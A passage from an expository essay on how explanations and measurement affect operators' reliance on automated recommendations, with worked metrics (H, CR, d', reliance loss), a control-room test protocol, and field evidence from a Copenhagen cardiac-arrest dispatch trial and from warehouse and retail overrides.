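A shadow price sometimes gives the operator a quick way to check that a plan is the cheapest. Under Plan B, relief on the first line cost €120 per MW. Suppose the tool lists every available shift of generation with its cost per MW of relief, and none is below €120. Then 50 MW of relief must cost at least 50 × €120 = €6,000, which is what Plan B costs. The operator can confirm that Plan B is the cheapest shift by reading down one column, provided that the list is complete and correct. This check doesn't work for switching plans, because their effects don't simply add up.

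Some recommendations can't be verified in time by any method. A simulator can show that a plan works if the forecast is right, but an operator at 5 p.m. can't confirm the demand at 7 p.m. Fok and Weld accept that explanations become less useful as outcomes depend more on chance or on facts that neither the person nor the software has.

Fok and Weld's argument implies that faithfulness matters less than researchers often assume, at least for a single decision. A path through a maze is just as easy to check if a separate program drew it afterwards. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring also defend post-hoc explanations that only approximate a model's reasoning. They point out that people rely on human experts even though the experts' stated reasons often don't match how they reached their judgements. But they count more things as help than Fok and Weld do. For example, an explanation may teach a doctor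 how changes in a patient's data would affect the output, which could be useful over many patients even if it doesn't reveal an error in the current case.

### Whether a check is worth the effort

An operator who could check a recommendation may still not bother. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh effort against benefit, often without being aware of it, when they decide whether to do a task themselves, check the software's answer or simply accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort, so people will check only if checking is easy enough or the benefit of a right answer is large enough.

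A simplified version of this account fits into one inequality. Let p be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d the share of wrong recommendations that a check would catch, L the loss that the operator avoids by catching one, and c the cost of the check, including any delay. Checking is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c.

Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong, a check catches 80% of the wrong ones and each catch avoids a loss of €20,000. A check is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × €20,000 = €1,600 on average. The operator should skip the check if reading a long explanation causes a delay that costs €2,000, but should do it if a clearer display cuts that cost to €500.

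If engineers improve the tool so that only one recommendation in fifty is wrong, the check is worth €320, and the operator should skip even the clearer display. As a tool gets more accurate, its explanations must cost less to use to be worth reading, unless a single error causes a very large loss, as it often does in mission-critical work. If the loss were €1 million, the same check would be worth €16,000.

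The account may also explain why explanations so often fail to reduce over-reliance in experiments. In some of them, checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues give the example of a reading-comprehension question, where reading the software's reasoning is about as much work as reading the passage. They predict that explanations will reduce over-reliance more when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check, and that people will over-rely less when a correct answer earns them more. Five maze studies with 731 participants largely supported these predictions.

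It is uncertain how well this carries over to control rooms. The participants were online workers with little at stake, and the researchers deliberately gave them perfect explanations. Operators have more reason to check because errors are more serious, but they may have less time to do it.

Operators also act on the error rate they believe the tool has, which may differ from the true one. Someone who thinks the tool is never wrong has no reason to check anything, however good the explanation is. The evidence that supporters of the reliability view demand would make explanations more useful, because an accurate performance record, broken down by type of situation, would show operators when checking is worthwhile.

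### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, thinks the problem starts when software recommends a decision. People tend to fixate on the recommendation, and the software then usually justifies it and explains why the alternatives are worse. Miller compares this with a friend called Bluster, who always announces what the right decision is and then defends it. Miller wants software to be more like another friend, Prudence, who asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it.

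In Miller's example, a doctor is diagnosing a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The software highlights the three most likely ones without choosing between them. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the software lists the evidence for that diagnosis, such as the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding, and the evidence against it, such as asymmetry and itchiness. The doctor can then do the same for the other two. A grid operator could likewise select Plan A, Plan B or a plan of their own and see the evidence for and against it.

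This resembles the maze with a path to every exit, because the operator can compare options instead of judging one in isolation. Miller also cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. That finding supports showing negative evidence, but it doesn't clearly support withholding the recommendation. A tool could recommend Plan A while showing at the top of the screen that the second line's 97% loading is the main reason to reject it.

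Withholding the recommendation can lead to worse decisions if the software is usually better than the operator. Suppose a tool picks the best plan 95% of the time, and operators who see only the evidence do so 85% of the time. Hiding the tool's choice then loses up to ten good decisions in every hundred. Miller limits the proposal to infrequent, medium- or high-stakes decisions that leave time to explore the options. Miller also expects it to require more mental effort and admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a version of the idea in *Towards the New XAI*. People made more accurate decisions and relied less on the software overall, but slightly more often failed to use it when it was right.

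### How much accuracy a check is worth

The two views have much in common. Neither side thinks that seeing the software's reasoning is enough to justify accepting its output, and neither would ban opaque systems. Fok and Weld also accept deferring to software with a good record. If a person is right 60% of the time and the software 99.999%, they think an unsure person is sensible to follow the software, even on the rare occasion when it turns out to be wrong. Shen and Wood accept that explanations can help engineers find faults, a use that Fok and Weld explicitly exclude from their argument.

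The two views differ about who checks and when. On the reliability view, engineers check the tool across many cases, before and during its use. These checks can show that, say, 5% of its recommendations are wrong, but not which ones. On the verifiability view, the operator checks the recommendation on the screen, and an explanation is useful if it helps the operator do that.

Both views conflict with the claim that explanations are as important as accuracy. Supporters of the reliability view think an explanation's only value to an operator is its measured effect on results, so they would choose an accurate opaque tool unless another tool did better in tests with operators. Supporters of the verifiability view think the value of explanations varies too much to rank them against accuracy in general.

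An example from Fok and Weld shows how much it can vary. Avery, working alone, classifies 80% of images correctly, and Blake 50%. They get help from software that is right only 10% of the time but gives explanations that let them recognise every correct answer. They accept those answers and do the rest themselves. If the software has accuracy a and the person has accuracy h, the pair's accuracy is

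a + (1 − a) × h.

Avery's rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, and Blake's to 55%. Software that is nearly always wrong has helped them both, but an opaque tool with the same accuracy could not have.

The same formula shows how much accuracy checking can replace. Suppose the alternative is an opaque tool that is right 95% of the time and that everyone follows. With perfect checks, Avery would do equally well with a tool that is right only 75% of the time, since 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95. Blake would need a tool that is right 90% of the time. The checks therefore make up for twenty percentage points of accuracy for Avery and five for Blake. An explanation that doesn't help either of them tell right answers from wrong ones doesn't make up for any.

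These figures depend on people doing as well on the cases the software gets wrong as on any others. In a control room, the software may fail on the hardest cases, where operators struggle too. If Avery could solve only 20% of the cases the 75% tool gets wrong, the pair would be right 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 80% of the time, and the opaque tool would be a much better choice.

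## How to measure trust in automated recommendations

A study of explanations should measure how well they help operators tell right recommendations from wrong ones. According to *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), older research mostly looked instead for ways to make people trust or follow advice more, often assuming the advice was perfect.

### Trust that matches capability

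Lee and See judge trust by its calibration, meaning how well it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the automation's capability and may lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and may lead to disuse.

An operator's trust can match a tool's average accuracy and still be wrong in particular conditions. Suppose a grid tool is right 95% of the time on ordinary days and 60% of the time in storms, and one decision in seven falls in a storm, so the tool is right 90% of the time overall. An operator who always expects 90% accuracy is correct on average, but slightly too suspicious on ordinary days and far too trusting in storms. Raising that expectation would worsen the overtrust in storms, while lowering it would lead the operator to reject more good advice on ordinary days.

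In Lee and See's terms, this operator's trust lacks temporal specificity, because it does not follow changes in the tool's capability from one situation to the next. Trust has functional specificity when it follows differences in capability between parts of a system. For example, an operator might trust the tool's switching plans but not its wind forecasts. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. If an operator knows that the tool does worse in storms but lowers their expectation only from 95% to 90%, their trust has poor resolution.

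A general inclination to trust machines poorly predicts misuse. Lee and See cite an experiment in which the automation's reliability was constant and people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest, as an idea to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

### What questionnaires capture

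Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. The most widely used questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). It has twelve statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", which people rate from 1 to 7.

In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), 540 people read short descriptions of applications such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant. Their scores on the trust scale were at least 1.5 standard deviations higher when the description showed a system that performed well or acted with integrity. The scores also predicted how willing people said they were to follow the system. But the participants only read about the systems, so the study couldn't test whether people with high scores would accept a wrong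 recommendation.

The scale also has weaknesses. An expert review in George Mason University's database of such scales notes that the developers tested single words, then turned them into statements without reporting how. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (2019) that the original version skews ratings toward the positive end. An average of 5 out of 7 therefore doesn't mean that operators trust a tool by the right amount. Comparing two displays is safer, because both groups answer the same skewed statements.

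Other questionnaires measure different aspects of trust. Madsen and Gregor's (2000) scale has separate groups of statements about reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* used six statements adapted from a scale by Merritt (2011), which participants answered after each block of 100 missions. If a questionnaire's total score includes understandability, an explanation can raise the score just by making the tool seem clearer, even if the operator gets no better at spotting its errors. Researchers could avoid this by reporting a separate score for each group of statements.

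Researchers have also used the word "trust" for behaviour. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (explainable AI), by Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), compares two experiments. Lai and Tan defined trust as the percentage of a machine's predictions that people followed, and found that explanations increased it. Cheng and colleagues measured trust with a survey and found that explanations had no effect. These results are compatible because the first experiment measured reliance and the second measured an attitude. Scharowski and colleagues recommend measuring both, since measuring only one can lead to false conclusions about the other. They also cite an older study by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally.

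Recent experiments have found only a loose connection between what people report about their trust or reliance and how they behave. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they relied on a system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so the reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour (0.425²). In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) found almost identical trust scores for two interfaces, 4.20 and 4.23, although people using the second were much more likely to abandon a correct judgement when the software was wrong.

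Questionnaires are still useful because trust may drop before operators stop consulting a tool, and researchers couldn't tell from a log of decisions why operators stopped using it. But researchers have to observe what operators do to find out whether they accept the right recommendations.

### Agreement and changes of mind

The behavioural measures are easiest to compare on the same set of decisions. Suppose an operator chooses between two plans in 100 cases, first alone and then again after seeing the tool's recommendation. The tool is right in 75 cases and wrong in 25.

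In the 75 cases where the tool is right, the operator has already picked the same plan in 50 and switches to it in 10 of the other 25. In the 25 cases where the tool is wrong, the operator has already made the same mistake in 5 and gives up a correct choice in 5 of the other 20. If the operator never changes a choice that the tool agrees with, they accept 60 of the 75 correct recommendations and reject 15 of the 25 wrong ones. So H is 0.80, CR is 0.60, and 75 of the 100 final decisions are correct.

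The *agreement rate* is the simplest measure:

agreement rate = decisions that match the recommendation ÷ all decisions.

The acceptance rate here is 70 ÷ 100, or 70%. It combines 60 correct acceptances with 10 wrong ones. It is also a weak measure of the tool's influence, because the operator had already chosen the same plan in 55 of those 70 cases.

The *switch fraction* leaves out the cases where the operator and the tool agreed from the start:

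switch fraction = changes to the tool's choice ÷ initial disagreements.

This gives 15 ÷ 45, or 33%. It is a better measure of influence, but it counts the 5 harmful switches the same as the 10 helpful ones.

For numerical estimates, researchers often use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|.

In the earlier sales example, where someone expecting 140 units saw a forecast of 100 and entered 120, the weight is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. Someone who entered 160 would also get 0.5, because the formula includes only the size of the change, not its direction. The weight can't be calculated if the advice equals the first estimate, and it doesn't measure the quality of the advice. An average can also hide the habit, described earlier, of giving every forecast the same weight.

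### Separating good switches from bad ones

Schemmer and colleagues object to H and CR because they don't measure what the person would have done without advice. An operator gets credit for accepting a correct recommendation even if they had already reached the same conclusion. Schemmer and colleagues therefore count only cases where the person initially disagreed with the recommendation, and use two rates.

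*Relative AI reliance* concerns cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice ÷ (switches to correct advice + failures to switch).

*Relative self-reliance* concerns cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong:

relative self-reliance = correct choices kept ÷ (correct choices kept + correct choices given up).

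In the example, relative AI reliance is 10 ÷ 25 = 0.40 and relative self-reliance is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. The operator accepted only 40% of the corrections that the tool offered, despite a high H of 0.80. CR understates how well the operator resisted bad advice, because 5 of the 10 wrong acceptances were mistakes they had already made alone.

Measuring reliance from operators' first choices has practical drawbacks. A skilled operator makes few initial mistakes, so their relative AI reliance may depend on only a few cases. Each operator's initial choices also determine which cases count, which makes operators harder to compare. Asking for a first choice takes time and may change behaviour. In a reanalysis of an experiment on predicting re-arrest, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found that people relied on the software more appropriately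 if they had to make their own prediction first. A grid company that measures reliance this way may therefore overestimate how appropriately operators rely on recommendations in a control room where they see them immediately.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance and finds no consensus about these measures. Ten experiments measured whether people accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two classified every combination of first choice, advice and final choice by whether the outcome was beneficial or detrimental. That includes cases where the person and the software make the same mistake and the person then corrects it, which Schemmer and colleagues leave out because they consider it collaboration rather than reliance.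 Those cases would matter in a control room, since an explanation might make an operator notice a problem with both their own plan and the software's.

The lack of consensus makes even the word "over-reliance" ambiguous. In the example, the operator accepted 10 of 25 wrong recommendations, which is an over-reliance of 40%. If only the correct choices that the operator gave up are counted, the rate is 5 of 20, or 25%. Raees and Papangelis divide those 5 by all 45 initial disagreements, which gives 11%.

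Judging each decision by its outcome can also be unfair. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern people can learn, from random ones, which nobody can detect. If a tool was better than the operator on average and all its errors were random, the best policy would be to accept every recommendation. The operator's CR would then be zero, and no training or explanation could raise it without making decisions worse.

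### Sensitivity and bias

An operator's H and CR can change because the operator has become better at telling right advice from wrong, or more willing to accept advice in general. Signal detection theory separates these two causes using the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

*Sensitivity* is the ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones:

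d′ = z(H) − z(1 − CR).

The term 1 − CR is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts. An operator who accepts 80% of the correct recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones has a d′ of zero, because their acceptance doesn't depend on whether the tool is right.

*Bias* is the general tendency to accept or reject:

c = −½[z(H) + z(1 − CR)].

A negative c means that the operator leans toward accepting, a positive c that they lean toward rejecting.

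Neither can be calculated if the operator accepts every correct recommendation or rejects every wrong one, because z is infinite at 0 and 1. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* replaced a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of cases. With 25 wrong recommendations, a perfect CR would then count as 0.98. This correction is reasonable, but it makes d′ for very good operators depend partly on how many wrong recommendations the test contained.

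The formulas also assume that operators' impressions of a recommendation's quality follow two bell curves of equal width, one for right recommendations and one for wrong ones. This may be roughly true in a laboratory task where all the errors are alike, but it is less plausible in a control room, where some errors are obvious and others are almost invisible.

### Three displays compared

Suppose a company tests three displays for the same tool. In each test, the tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 75 are correct. Accepting a wrong recommendation causes a loss of ten units, and rejecting a correct one causes a loss of one unit.

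| | Display 1 | Display 2 | Display 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| CR | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Agreement rate | 70% | 79% | 87% |
| Correct decisions | 75 | 84 | 82 |
| Wrong acceptances | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Wrong rejections | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Loss in units | 115 | 106 | 153 |
| d′ | 1.09 | 1.66 | 1.50 |
| c | −0.29 | −0.58 | −1.00 |

For display 3, z(0.96) is 1.75 and z(1 − 0.40) is 0.25, so d′ is 1.75 − 0.25 = 1.50 and c is −½(1.75 + 0.25) = −1.00. The loss is 15 × 10 + 3 × 1 = 153.

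A company that looked only at the agreement rate would choose display 3, which has the largest loss. An operator who accepted every recommendation would have an even higher agreement rate, 100%, and would lose 250 units. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023) warns against confusing how much people rely on a system with how good their decisions are.

Display 2 has the most correct decisions, but only two more than display 3. Display 3 scores well above display 1 on both correct decisions and d′, even though its cost is 38 units higher. Neither measure accounts for some mistakes being worse than others. Display 3 would have a lower cost than display 2 only if a wrong acceptance cost less than 0.6 times as much as a wrong rejection.

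The bias towards agreeing (c) is twice as strong with display 2 as with display 1, although operators accept the same number of wrong recommendations with both. It is stronger because they accept more correct recommendations with display 2. A more negative c is therefore evidence of harm only if CR has also fallen.

Some of these differences disappear if a study reports only one overall figure. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, explanations raised a combined measure of appropriate reliance, but people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%).

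The rankings also depend on how often the tool is wrong. If it were right 98% of the time and operators kept the same H and CR, they would make about 949 correct decisions out of 1,000 with display 3 and about 914 with display 2. The losses would be almost equal, at 159 units for display 3 and 158 for display 2. A company should therefore recalculate both totals with the error rate it expects in use.

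None of the displays looks good next to an operator who rejects everything. With a tool that is right 75% of the time, that operator would lose only 75 units, because all 75 mistakes would be the cheap kind. Operators using display 2 are good enough at spotting errors to do better than this, but they accept too readily for these costs. On the bell-curve model, the bias that minimises the expected loss is

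c = ln(10 × 25 ÷ 75) ÷ d′ = 1.20 ÷ 1.66 = 0.73.

With that bias and the same d′, they would reject nearly half of the correct recommendations and all but one or two of the wrong ones. Their loss would fall from 106 units to about 49.

### Comparison with an ideal decision-maker

Guo and colleagues base their method on comparisons of this kind. They argue that judging acceptances one by one can lead to contradictory diagnoses. Suppose people using a tool do better than they would alone but worse than the tool would alone. They would have done better by always following it, so they seem to rely on it too little. Yet if most of their mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, they rely on it too much by the usual definition.

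The method needs the person's own first choice, the tool's recommendation and a payoff for each outcome. The payoffs may penalise some outcomes more than others. The baseline, R₀, is the expected payoff of the better of two fixed policies: always following the tool or always following one's own judgement. The benchmark, R, is the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who, in each case, follows whichever source is more likely to do well. The difference between R and R₀ is the most anyone could gain by choosing case by case instead of keeping to the better fixed policy.

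The actual payoff, B, usually falls short of R. To find out why, Guo and colleagues calculate a further figure, M, which is what the ideal decision-maker would achieve if they had to follow the tool exactly as often as the real people did. This divides the shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − M) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (M − B) ÷ (R − R₀).

Reliance loss comes from following the tool too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

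In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, a grid tool and an operator disagree about which of two plans is better. Sixty cases are routine, and the tool is right in 80% of them. The other 40 occur during maintenance work, and the tool is right in 30% of them. Always following the tool gives 48 + 12 = 60 correct decisions, and never following it gives 40, so R₀ is 60. The ideal decision-maker follows the tool only in the routine cases and gets 48 + 28 = 76 right.

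The real operator follows the tool in 50 routine cases and 20 maintenance cases, and gets 62 decisions right. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the tool 70 times would do so in all 60 routine cases and 10 maintenance cases, and would get 72 right. The reliance loss is (76 − 72) ÷ 16 = 25%, and the discrimination loss is (72 − 62) ÷ 16 = 62.5%. Telling the operator to trust the tool a little less in general could recover at most 4 correct decisions. To recover the other 10, the operator would need to know that the tool does badly during maintenance.

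This distinction can change a study's conclusion. In an experiment with law-school admission questions, the researchers suspected that explanations had failed because people relied on the software too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that most of the loss came from relying on it in the wrong cases.

It is hard to estimate what an ideal decision-maker could have known. In the grid example, this requires estimating how often the tool is right during maintenance, but if every case is unique, there are no similar cases to estimate from. Treating each outcome as knowable in advance overstates how well the ideal decision-maker could do, while grouping roughly similar cases may understate it. Guo and colleagues use these two methods as upper and lower bounds. Their framework also assumes that the person chooses either the tool's answer or their own, so it doesn't cover an operator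 who combines parts of both plans or thinks of a third.

### A protocol for a control room

Most of these measures come from laboratories. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and researchers have mostly studied one-off interactions. Measuring reliance among trained operators over a longer period would require both simulator sessions and records from live work.

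A company should first decide what counts as a correct recommendation and how serious each kind of mistake is. On a power grid, this includes deciding whether a line may run at 98% of its limit or only at 95%. If the company sets these standards after seeing the results, it can choose ones that make almost any display look good.

The simulator sessions would contain planted errors, which would be too dangerous in live operation. The test could follow the study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which participants all checked the same 20 security alerts, of which 14 were right and 6 wrong. The researchers included wrong alerts with high confidence and right ones with low confidence, so that participants couldn't just follow the confidence figure.

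The vehicle-assignment experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* includes another useful precaution. In 10% of the cases where the recommendation was correct, the display showed a flaw in the tool's reasoning that didn't affect the answer. Participants therefore had to work out whether a mistake mattered, as an operator would, rather than reject a plan as soon as they noticed one.

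Planted errors should resemble the tool's real errors, such as missing a change in the maintenance schedule. Each operator should use every display being compared, in random order, with different but equally difficult scenarios for each. In some scenarios, operators would record a first choice before seeing the recommendation, so that the company can calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In the rest, they would follow normal working practice. Comparing the two sets would show whether asking for a first choice changes what operators do.

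A few sessions without the tool would give a baseline for how well operators work alone. Repeating these sessions later would also show whether operators are losing skills, which Raees and Papangelis say researchers rarely measure.

In live work, the company would log each recommendation, what the display showed, the operator's decision, how long the decision took and any plan the operator used instead. Experts would later judge both the recommendation and the replacement plan, because the replacement may be even worse. They would use only information available at the time and would not know which plan the operator chose. Where possible, they would run both plans in a simulator, because operators see only the result of the plan they carried out.

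The experts also have to check some of the recommendations that operators accepted, because CR depends on how many of those were wrong. If operators override 100 of 1,000 recommendations, for example, the experts might find that 15 of the 100 were wrong. If they then check a random 90 of the 900 accepted recommendations and find 2 errors, the operators probably accepted about 20 wrong recommendations in all, and CR is about 15 ÷ (15 + 20) = 0.43. This estimate is very rough, since 2 errors in 90 are compatible with a CR anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.9. A larger sample would narrow the range. The experts could also check a larger share of the risky decisions, as long as they corrected for that when calculating the rates.

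The company should repeat these measurements over several months and after every major software update. Operators may become less careful after a long run of correct recommendations, or more suspicious after one memorable failure, and a single session would miss both changes. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* includes a three-statement version of the Jian scale, short enough to use after each session. The agreement rate is also useful as a warning signal that is easy to track. If it jumps from 80% to 95% in a month, something has changed, but the company needs H and CR to tell whether the change is good.

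Simulator results may overestimate CR. If a quarter of the recommendations in a session are wrong, operators will learn to check carefully, but they may stop doing so in a control room where the tool is wrong one time in fifty. Making planted errors rarer would help, but the sessions would then produce less data on the cases that matter most.

### How many errors a test needs

That is a serious problem, because CR depends only on the wrong recommendations. If operators reject 15 of 25, CR is 0.60. If the 25 decisions are independent, the approximate 95% range is

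0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 25) = 0.60 ± 0.19,

or about 0.41 to 0.79. The operators might be missing most of the errors or catching nearly four in five. With 75 correct recommendations and an H of 0.92, the corresponding range for H is only about ±0.06.

A test of this size could not reliably detect a difference in CR between display 2 and display 3. With 25 wrong recommendations per display, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between a CR of 0.60 and one of 0.40 is about −0.07 to 0.47, which includes zero. The company would need roughly 95 wrong recommendations per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. A live tool that is right 98% of the time would have to make about 4,750 recommendations per display to produce that many wrong ones.

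If ten operators judge the same 25 planted errors, they make 250 decisions, but these give less information than decisions on 250 separate errors would. If one error is very easy to spot, all ten operators will catch it. Each operator also has habits that affect all their decisions. The analysis should account for differences between errors and between operators. The company would learn more from adding new errors than from showing the same ones to more people.

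## Whether an accurate system produces good decisions without explanations

A company that has measured H and CR can also work out whether to have people review the tool's recommendations or carry them all out automatically. Operators who review them will catch some of the tool's mistakes but also reject some of its correct answers.

### When review beats automatic acceptance

Suppose there are two plans to choose from and the tool picks the better one with probability r. The final decision is right if the tool is right and the operator accepts, or if the tool is wrong and the operator rejects:

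chance of a right decision = r × H + (1 − r) × CR.

Automatic acceptance gives a right decision with probability r. Compared with that, review corrects a share (1 − r) × CR of all decisions and spoils a share r × (1 − H). If a wrong acceptance costs k times as much as a wrong rejection, review is better only if

k × (1 − r) × CR > r × (1 − H).

The table applies this to operators with an H of 0.92 and a CR of 0.60, the rates for display 2 in the earlier comparison.

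| Right decisions with automatic acceptance (r) | Right decisions with review | Review pays if k is above |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 84.0% | 0.4 |
| 90% | 88.8% | 1.2 |
| 95% | 90.4% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 91.7% | 13.2 |

Review by the same operators improves decisions when the tool is mediocre but worsens them when it is good. If wrongly accepting a recommendation is as harmful as wrongly rejecting one, their review helps only until the tool is right about 88% of the time. If a wrong acceptance is ten times as harmful, review helps until the tool is right about 98.7% of the time.

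For the overloaded power line, wrongly rejecting Plan A means paying €6,000 for Plan B. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, review is therefore worthwhile if wrongly accepting Plan A costs more than about €15,200 on average. An overload that spreads to other lines could easily cost more.

The condition also shows how an explanation could make review worthwhile. With a 95% accurate tool and equal costs, if an explanation raises CR from 0.60 to 0.80 but doesn't change H, operators make 91.4% of decisions correctly, which is still worse than the 95% achieved without review. If it instead raises H from 0.92 to 0.97 but doesn't change CR, they make about 95.2% correctly, slightly better than without review. The tool makes nineteen correct recommendations for every wrong one, so preventing needless overrides matters more than catching errors unless k is 19 or higher.

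Supporters of the reliability view can't assume that decisions will be as accurate as the tool, because an operator using a tool that is 95% accurate may make the right decision only 90.4% of the time. Supporters of explanations can reply that k is rarely close to 1 in mission-critical work, but they then have to show that explanations raise CR, not just acceptance.

The formula overstates the benefit of review when there are more than two options, because some of the operators' replacement plans will also be wrong. If only half of these plans are right, review of the 75% tool gives 76.5% right decisions instead of 84%.

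### Alerts to emergency dispatchers

Field evidence on these questions is scarce, and the best comes from an emergency call centre in Copenhagen. A machine-learning model analysed live calls and estimated, second by second, the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest. Dispatchers who recognise an arrest can tell the caller how to start cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) before the ambulance arrives.

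*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of the model, run from September 2018 to December 2019. When the model suspected an arrest, a random number determined whether an alert appeared on the dispatcher's screen. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they heeded it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once. The researchers randomised 5,242 calls. After they removed the false alarms and some other groups, such as calls where somebody had already begun CPR, 654 confirmed arrests remained.

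Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. Dispatchers gave CPR instructions in 64.8% of cases with the alert and 61.9% without it, also not a significant difference. Yet across all 169,049 calls the model processed, it detected 85.0% of arrests, while dispatchers detected only 77.5%.

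Part of the reason is that dispatchers working without alerts already recognised nine in ten of the arrests that the model had flagged. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, notes that the model and the dispatchers missed the same patients, although the model missed fewer. Following every alert could have raised recognition by at most 9.5 percentage points, and Blomberg and colleagues had sized the trial to detect a difference of ten. Their figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven, so the alerts may have helped with a good share of the arrests that dispatchers would otherwise have missed.

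The alerts were also usually wrong. Only 17.8% of them corresponded to a real arrest, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. From a dispatcher's point of view the tool was not accurate, which weakens the trial as evidence that accuracy isn't enough.

Whether the dispatchers were wrong to use their own judgement depends on k. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that obeying every alert would have found 54 more arrests and sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens (an increase of 2.7%), or 28 ambulances for each additional arrest. By the break-even condition, the dispatchers' judgement was better than obeying every alert only if a needless ambulance does more than one twenty-eighth of the harm of a missed arrest. Many people would accept 28 wasted journeys to find one more arrest, though an ambulance on a false alarm can't go to anyone else. By obeying every alert,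 dispatchers would also have recognised other arrests about 20 seconds sooner.

The model gave no reasons for its alerts, and Hildt thinks this could have contributed to the dispatchers' reluctance. But Hildt also lists poor training, lack of trust and the false alerts as possible causes, and points out that nobody has studied which of them mattered. Blomberg and colleagues regret not giving the dispatchers more education about the model, and want it to produce fewer false alerts.

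The dispatcher would have had to take in an explanation within seconds, while talking to the caller. It might have highlighted the words that triggered the alert, but the dispatcher had just heard them. Asking the caller whether the patient was breathing may have been a quicker check. A trial with four groups would help separate the causes by comparing plain alerts, explained alerts, extra training, and explained alerts with extra training. The question matters in practice because dispatchers still fail to recognise up to a quarter of arrests during the first call, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a review from late 2025.

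### Overrides in warehouses and shops

Warehouses and retailers have far more data on people overriding algorithms. Mistakes there are less serious than in a control room, so k is probably closer to 1, but the data come from people doing their real jobs.

In Alibaba's warehouses, workers receive instructions from an algorithm on which items to pack, in what order and in which box. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that this slowed packing. Sometimes the workers had information that the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. At other times they couldn't or wouldn't follow the instructions exactly, for example when fitting items tightly into a small box was too fiddly.

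Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They didn't explain the instructions to the workers. In a randomised experiment, this cut the rate of switching to larger boxes from 29.5% to 23.8% for those packages, and cut their average packing time by 4.5%. At least part of the problem, then, was that the original instructions were hard to carry out. A grid company might have the same problem if its operators keep rejecting switching plans that take too many steps.

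In Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, merchants at a car parts retailer could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, lowering it for mature and declining products but raising it for products whose sales were still growing. This was probably because the tool had little sales history for the newer products, while the merchants knew something about the market.

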